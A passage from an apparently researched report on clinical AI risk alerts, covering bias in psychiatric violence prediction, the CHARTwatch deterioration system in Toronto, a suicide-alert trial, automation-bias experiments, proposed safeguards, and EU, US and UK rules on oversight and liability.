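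The rule would exclude police arrival from the model if patients who came with police were slightly less violent than otherwise similar patients but staff recorded more incidents for them, and would keep it if they really were more violent. To apply the rule, a hospital needs some evidence of what happened beyond its own incident reports. It also needs to keep collecting data on race, even if the model doesn't use it, so that someone can check the model's errors by group.

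Reweighting keeps all the inputs but makes some records count for more in training, to weaken the link between group and outcome. *Telepsychiatry and Artificial Intelligence* describes a test at Utrecht's university hospital, where reweighting significantly reduced bias in favour of men in a model that predicted repeat prescriptions of benzodiazepines, a type of sedative. It might narrow the gaps in Toronto too, but it can't add incidents that staff failed to record or remove incidents that staff provoked.

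None of these adjustments guarantees that patients will be better off. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* that fairness should also account for patients' outcomes, which most methods ignore. For a violence model, that would mean counting which patients were secluded or sedated after a flag and which got help.

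The CAMH team also suggests using the model's unfair predictions to learn about inequities in patients' experiences and care. For example, the high false-alarm rate for patients who came with police could lead a hospital to examine how officers hand patients over, or whether nurses overestimate the risk from patients who arrive in handcuffs. The hospital could do this without flagging individual patients, who would be harmed by false alarms. This is still a proposal, and a hospital would have to show that changing its handovers reduced restraint or injuries.

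The team considers it critical to reduce the unfairness so that deployed models don't reinforce or worsen existing disparities. It doesn't rule out using such models, but a clinician's review is unlikely to be enough protection. In a May 2025 talk, summarised in Digital Health Canada's *AI and Health Equity* (2025), CAMH researchers reported that their experiments with people using AI advice suggested clinical oversight may not correct these biases. They argued for rethinking how developers design and deploy AI where it could make inequities worse. Laura Sikstrom, an anthropologist at the hospital and one of Dharma's co-authors, says that avoiding harm is not enough and that health technologies must actively redress it (*All's fair in health and AI*, a profile by the Canadian health charity AMS).

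## Alerts, required responses and legal responsibility

A hospital can fairly hold clinicians responsible for how they respond to a warning only if they can judge whether the warning is right and have the time and authority to disagree with it. Staff in the Dutch pilot had the authority to disagree but almost no information to help them judge the score. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto planned its use of alerts far more thoroughly. Since 2020, its CHARTwatch software has warned staff on the general medical ward when a patient may be about to die or need intensive care.

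### What happens after a CHARTwatch alert

The software runs every hour and uses each patient's age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results to put them in a low-, medium- or high-risk group. According to *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022), when a patient becomes high-risk, the software messages the phones of the patient's doctors and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Charge nurses also get a list of every patient's risk group twice a day. They use it to match experienced nurses with the patients at highest risk and to avoid giving one nurse several of them. The palliative care team gets a daily list of newly high-risk patients and asks their doctors whether a consultation would help.

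The message gives the patient's name and a link to the hospital's protocol, but no reasons for the alert. Under the protocol, a doctor should reassess the patient within an hour, look for causes such as infection or bleeding, and discuss the plan with the bedside nurse. The doctor should also order vital sign checks every four hours for two days, record the assessment, and find out within a day what treatment the patient would want if they got worse.

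A doctor can do all this without knowing why the score is high. The doctor bases treatment on new evidence from examining the patient. They are then responsible for their own examination, which is fairer than holding them responsible for a calculation they couldn't check.

Before setting the threshold, the developers asked clinicians how many false alarms they would accept. Clinicians recommended two for each correct alert, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 33%. They also thought that predicting much less than 24 to 48 hours ahead would leave too little time to act, and that they wouldn't know how to respond to predictions further ahead. At the chosen threshold, the model identified about half the patients in old records who deteriorated, which the clinicians considered useful.

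In its first 19 months of live use, the system did slightly worse than the clinicians had asked for. About 26% of flagged hospital stays ended in death or included a transfer to intensive care, so there were nearly three false alarms for each correct flag. Sensitivity was about 56%. Staff received an average of 2.6 alerts a day for 84 patients. At that rate, a 20-bed ward would get about four alerts a week.

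The team kept the number of alerts low by limiting repeats. The software sends another alert about the same patient only if 48 hours have passed and the patient has left the high-risk group and re-entered it. In March 2022, after staff pointed out that a few patients were setting off very large numbers of alerts, the team also began silencing each patient's alerts after the fifth.

Staff didn't always follow the protocol, even though it was clear. Pou-Prom and colleagues found that staff took patients' vital signs often enough in the day after an alert for 65% of alerts in the first few months and 74% by early 2022.

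### Fewer deaths, but an uncertain cause

The hospital's researchers published their evaluation in September 2024. *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), by Unity Health Toronto, which runs St. Michael's, reports that 1.6% of 4,023 patients died while the system was in use, compared with 2.1% of 9,626 patients before. These figures exclude patients receiving palliative care. The difference of half a percentage point is equivalent to about 20 deaths among 4,023 patients. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, the risk of death was 26% lower while the system was in use.

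The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises emergency medicine research, raises doubts about the evaluation. The confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to no change, and the result would not have been statistically significant if seven patients had had different outcomes. Most of the "before" period came before the COVID-19 pandemic, and all of the "after" period fell during it. Several of the evaluation's authors also invented CHARTwatch and may gain a stake in the start-up that acquired it.

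On wards that didn't use the system, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. That change could have been chance, but the data are also compatible with a fall as large as the one on the CHARTwatch ward. The share of patients who reached the high-risk group fell from 17% before the launch to 12% after it. The later patients may have been less ill to begin with, although earlier treatment could also have kept some of them below the threshold.

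The evidence is stronger for a different system, which analyses what nurses enter in patients' records to warn of physical deterioration. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use it or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on the units with the system and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

A required response can also reach patients whom staff tend to overlook. The CHARTwatch protocol required doctors to ask patients whether they wanted resuscitation. After CHARTwatch was introduced, the share of homeless patients with a new record of this preference rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change for other patients.

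### Where psychiatry differs

After a false alarm on a medical ward, the patient gets an examination and some extra blood pressure readings. On a psychiatric ward, the patient could spend a night in a locked room. A PPV of 26% is quite acceptable when an alert leads only to extra checks, but it is too low to justify locking someone in a room.

Doctors can also check a medical alert with blood tests and a physical examination, which will often show whether a patient has a serious infection. No test shows whether a patient will hit a nurse tonight, so psychiatric staff have to rely largely on talking to the patient. Medical patients usually want the doctor to find the problem, but a psychiatric patient may have good reason to say little.

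The outcomes differ too. Hospitals record nearly every death, but many assaults go unreported, as in the Dutch pilot. A warning about violence may also be self-fulfilling, unlike a warning about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

A psychiatric ward could still copy much of the Toronto team's planning. It could agree on a tolerable number of false alarms before choosing a threshold, decide who receives each flag, and write down how they should respond. It could also copy the silent trial, in which the software ran for months without showing staff its results. During the trial, the team discovered that the software was reading "Na", the chemical symbol for sodium, as a missing value.

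The psychiatric equivalent of the one-hour medical examination might be a visit within an hour from a nurse who knows the patient. The protocol wouldn't need to mention seclusion, because a nurse who found an emergency would already have procedures to follow.

### A trial of suicide-risk alerts

How an alert appears on screen can determine whether anyone acts on it. In *Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two alert designs at three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some neurological illnesses raise the risk of suicide, but the clinics didn't routinely ask every patient about suicide.

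When a patient checked in, a model used their diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic details to estimate their risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the software randomly chose whether to interrupt the clinician with an alert window or show the words "Elevated Suicide Risk Score" in a side panel of the patient's record. The model flagged 596 of 7,732 appointments over six months, or about four to six a day.

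| | Interrupting alert | Side panel only |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contained an assessment after that decision | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The interrupting alert clearly got more attention. But clinicians declined to act on more than half of these alerts, and when they agreed to assess the patient, the notes contained no assessment about half the time. The side panel may have had no effect, since staff at the same clinics had recorded an assessment for 7.7% of similar patients a year earlier, with neither alert in place.

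The trial didn't test whether the alerts prevent suicide attempts. It was too small, and it had no randomised comparison with ordinary care because every flagged patient got one of the two alerts. Walsh and colleagues found no record of suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the following 30 days. If the model's estimates had been accurate, at least about 12 of the flagged appointments should have been followed by an attempt. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk or the hospital's records missed attempts.

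Six months is also a short time to judge an interruptive alert, because clinicians may eventually learn to dismiss it. Colin Walsh, who led the trial, said that health systems need to weigh the effectiveness of such alerts against their possible downsides (quoted in AJMC, 2025). An alert would also add less on a psychiatric ward than in a neurology clinic, because ward staff should already be asking about suicide.

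### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues measured its effects in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked them to judge the likely causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

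Some of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. This should have helped them notice when the model was relying on something irrelevant. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the biased model, and the small improvement over having no explanation could easily have been due to chance.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls about mental health emergencies and asked them to choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias by race or religion. But when a biased model recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the model flagged a risk of violence without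 recommending a response, their decisions remained unbiased.

Both experiments used written cases, and a nurse seeing a real patient has far more information. Still, the results suggest that the wording of an alert may matter more than an explanation of how the software reached it. The CHARTwatch developers chose not to explain individual alerts, partly because they thought details could overload doctors or mislead them about the cause of the problem.

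The opposite problem is alert fatigue, which may be why staff muted alerts from the bedroom cameras in Essex. *MEWS++*, a 2020 paper on predicting deterioration, cites evidence that staff respond more slowly as the number of alarms that need no action increases. A ward could easily have both problems if experienced nurses ignore nearly every alert and a temporary worker believes them all.

A low score can mislead staff too. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (2023) describes a theoretical risk with sepsis software. If a doctor hasn't ordered any tests, the software may give a low score because it has little data, and the doctor may be reassured and put off the tests. Similarly, a psychiatric patient could get a low score because nobody has talked to them all day and their notes therefore contain nothing worrying.

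### Seven safeguards and the evidence for them

A psychiatric hospital could require a clinician to assess the patient and record the findings before using any restrictive intervention prompted by a flag. The record should justify the restriction without relying on the score. This rule has reasoning but no empirical evidence behind it in psychiatry, though medical wards use similar ones. In a workflow from Stanford, nurses assess the patient and confirm the alert before they discuss it with doctors. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues, in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, cite a sepsis alert that was linked to fewer deaths only when clinicians confirmed it within three hours. Confirmation may have helped, or wards that gave better care may just have confirmed alerts faster. The rule would need an exception for an attack already under way, when staff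 can't stop to write notes.

The evidence is better for a supportive first response, such as a conversation, a walk or a call to a relative. Coercion fell in the Swiss checklist trial, where nurses received a list of options that began with milder ones. In the Finnish study, high scores tended to fall after walks and activities but not after seclusion. But no trial described here gave two groups of wards the same flags and required only one group to start with support, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from starting with support.

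Staff could also log their reasons both for acting on a flag and for overriding it. If only overrides needed a reason, a tired nurse would find it easier to comply. The case for logging rests on argument rather than direct evidence, and the Vanderbilt trial suggests that logging would be hard to do well. Clinicians there could add a comment to any alert but did so only 40 times in 596 appointments. A short list of reasons, such as "I have just spoken to the patient", would probably produce more usable records than a blank comment box. The hospital would then have to compare those reasons with what happened next, which nobody did in the Dutch pilot.

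Risk scores should expire because a forecast for the next 24 hours is useless on day three, yet a "high-risk" label can stay in the notes for years and influence people who don't know how old it is. Kyron's study of daily reports supports this indirectly, since models that relied on admission data raised more false alarms as the stay went on. CHARTwatch recalculates its risk groups every hour. Neither example shows that removing old scores changes how staff treat patients, but researchers could test this fairly easily with written cases. The hospital would still need to keep expired scores for audit.

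No flag should trigger a restriction automatically. None of the systems described here locks a door by itself, but a hospital protocol can have much the same effect. The Dutch clinic, for example, was supposed to isolate anyone with a checklist score of 6. The case against automatic restriction rests mainly on principle, but Adam and colleagues' experiment supports the related precaution of having the software describe a risk without recommending a response.

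Patients could have the right to see a flag and challenge it. They may know something missing from their record, for example that a recorded "assault" was an attempt to get away from another patient. The St. Michael's team consulted patients and families about this and decided that doctors should discuss predictions with patients when clinically appropriate. That leaves the choice to the doctor, which is weak protection for a detained patient. There is no evidence yet on whether access would improve decisions. It might distress some patients, and others might learn which answers to avoid. Those risks are reasons to plan the conversation carefully, but they don't justify keeping a flag secret from someone who loses leave because of it.

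Finally, hospitals should audit false alarms, although the evidence for this comes more from experience than from experiments. The CHARTwatch committee reviewed sensitivity, PPV and the number of alerts weekly at first and later monthly, and staff feedback led to the limit on repeat alerts. A psychiatric audit should also count missed incidents, compare groups of patients and record what staff did after each flag. An audit would count prevented incidents as false alarms, and these incidents also complicate retraining. If staff keep flagged patients safe, a model retrained on the new records may learn to rate similar patients as low risk. Pou-Prom and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem.

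### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them properly. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and ignore or override it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. The Dutch pilot would have met only part of this standard, because staff could ignore the scores but had little help in interpreting them.

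These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of how people use them (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the rules on human oversight (SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*).

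A tool that predicts self-harm or violence would probably fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A maker might argue that a violence score has no medical purpose because violence isn't an illness. If regulators accepted that, the tools most likely to lead to restraint could face the fewest checks. In the meantime, existing medical device and data protection law applies. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person.

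### When American law treats an alert as a device

In the United States, some decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Guidance from the FDA (2026), the American device regulator, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or patterns of signals from sensors.
- It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
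- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Wristbands and radio tags would fail the first condition if their makers sold them to predict violence or self-harm, because the software analyses a continuous stream of measurements. PRIME might pass it, since the FDA doesn't generally treat routine vital signs taken now and then as a pattern. The Dutch spreadsheet would fail the fourth condition because it gave staff no reasons for the scores.

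How far ahead software predicts also affects whether it is regulated as a device. In one of the FDA's examples, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems, but the same software is a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. By analogy, most software that forecasts self-harm or violence for the next day would probably be a device too. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) similarly lists recommendations that need a response within about 24 hours among the functions that the agency regulates. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical", so it is less clear whether software that makes seven-day forecasts would be a device.

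Cooley also criticises the agency for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The later experiments with clinicians provide much better support. They also raise doubt about the fourth condition's assumption that professionals who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations made no clear difference to clinicians' accuracy when the model was biased.

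The guidance isn't binding, and it covers the maker's obligations. If a patient is hurt, a court would have to decide separately whether the hospital or its staff were negligent.

### Unsettled rules in Britain

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a device. The agency's National Commission on AI in healthcare received 761 responses to a call for evidence, and 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient (HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026)). According to *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, the main criticism was that the rules were written for static devices.

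The National AI Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include continuous monitoring of devices in use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients, according to Pathology in Practice's *Report sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in UK healthcare*. The government and the MHRA have not yet formally responded. Minutes of the commission's second meeting record that members agreed uncertainty about liability was significantly holding back the use of AI in healthcare.

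Doctors and nurses answer to their regulators for their decisions, whether or not software advised them. NHS trusts usually pay compensation when their staff are negligent, and can also be at fault themselves, for example by buying an unsuitable system or not training staff to use it. NHS England's principles for bedroom cameras describe good practice for trusts but don't determine who pays compensation when something goes wrong.

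### Ignoring a correct alert

If a nurse dismisses a flag and the patient then attempts suicide, English law wouldn't treat the nurse as negligent merely because the flag was right. A court would ask whether a responsible body of nurses would have done the same, and whether their reasons were logical. The family would also have to show that a proper response would probably have prevented the harm. A nurse who had sat with the patient and written down why she disagreed with the flag would be in a far stronger position than one who had reset the alarm without seeing the patient. American malpractice law varies by state but also generally compares clinicians with reasonably careful colleagues.

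A hospital would take a legal risk by dismissing a flag on the grounds that most flags are false. In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a voluntary psychiatric patient who took her own life after doctors let her go home on leave. Human rights law required the trust to take reasonable steps to protect her if it knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to her life. An expert put the risk at 5% when she left, 10% the next day and 20% the day after. The court decided that this risk was real and that the trust had failed in its duty.

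Many of the tools described earlier have a PPV in that range, at least for self-harm in general. A flag could therefore become evidence that a hospital should have known about a danger, even if 19 out of 20 such flags were false. Staff wouldn't have to restrain every flagged patient, because the duty is to do what is reasonable, and the court would also consider the patient's freedom. But a hospital that introduces alerts without enough staff to respond to them may create a record of warnings it ignored.

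Staff can also break the law by overreacting to an alert. A flag does not give them the power to restrain or seclude a patient. Under English law, force has to be necessary and proportionate to the situation staff face, and a patient restrained only because of a score could have a claim against the hospital. Fear of blame for a missed suicide might still push clinicians towards restriction, since a death leads to an inquest, while unnecessary close observation rarely leads to any inquiry.

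A hospital could reduce that pressure by stating in its policy which response it expects, for example a conversation within the hour, and by providing enough staff to carry it out. Staff who followed the policy and recorded their reasons could then show that they had acted reasonably, even if the patient later came to harm. If they couldn't get to the patient because the ward was short-staffed, the hospital should be held responsible.
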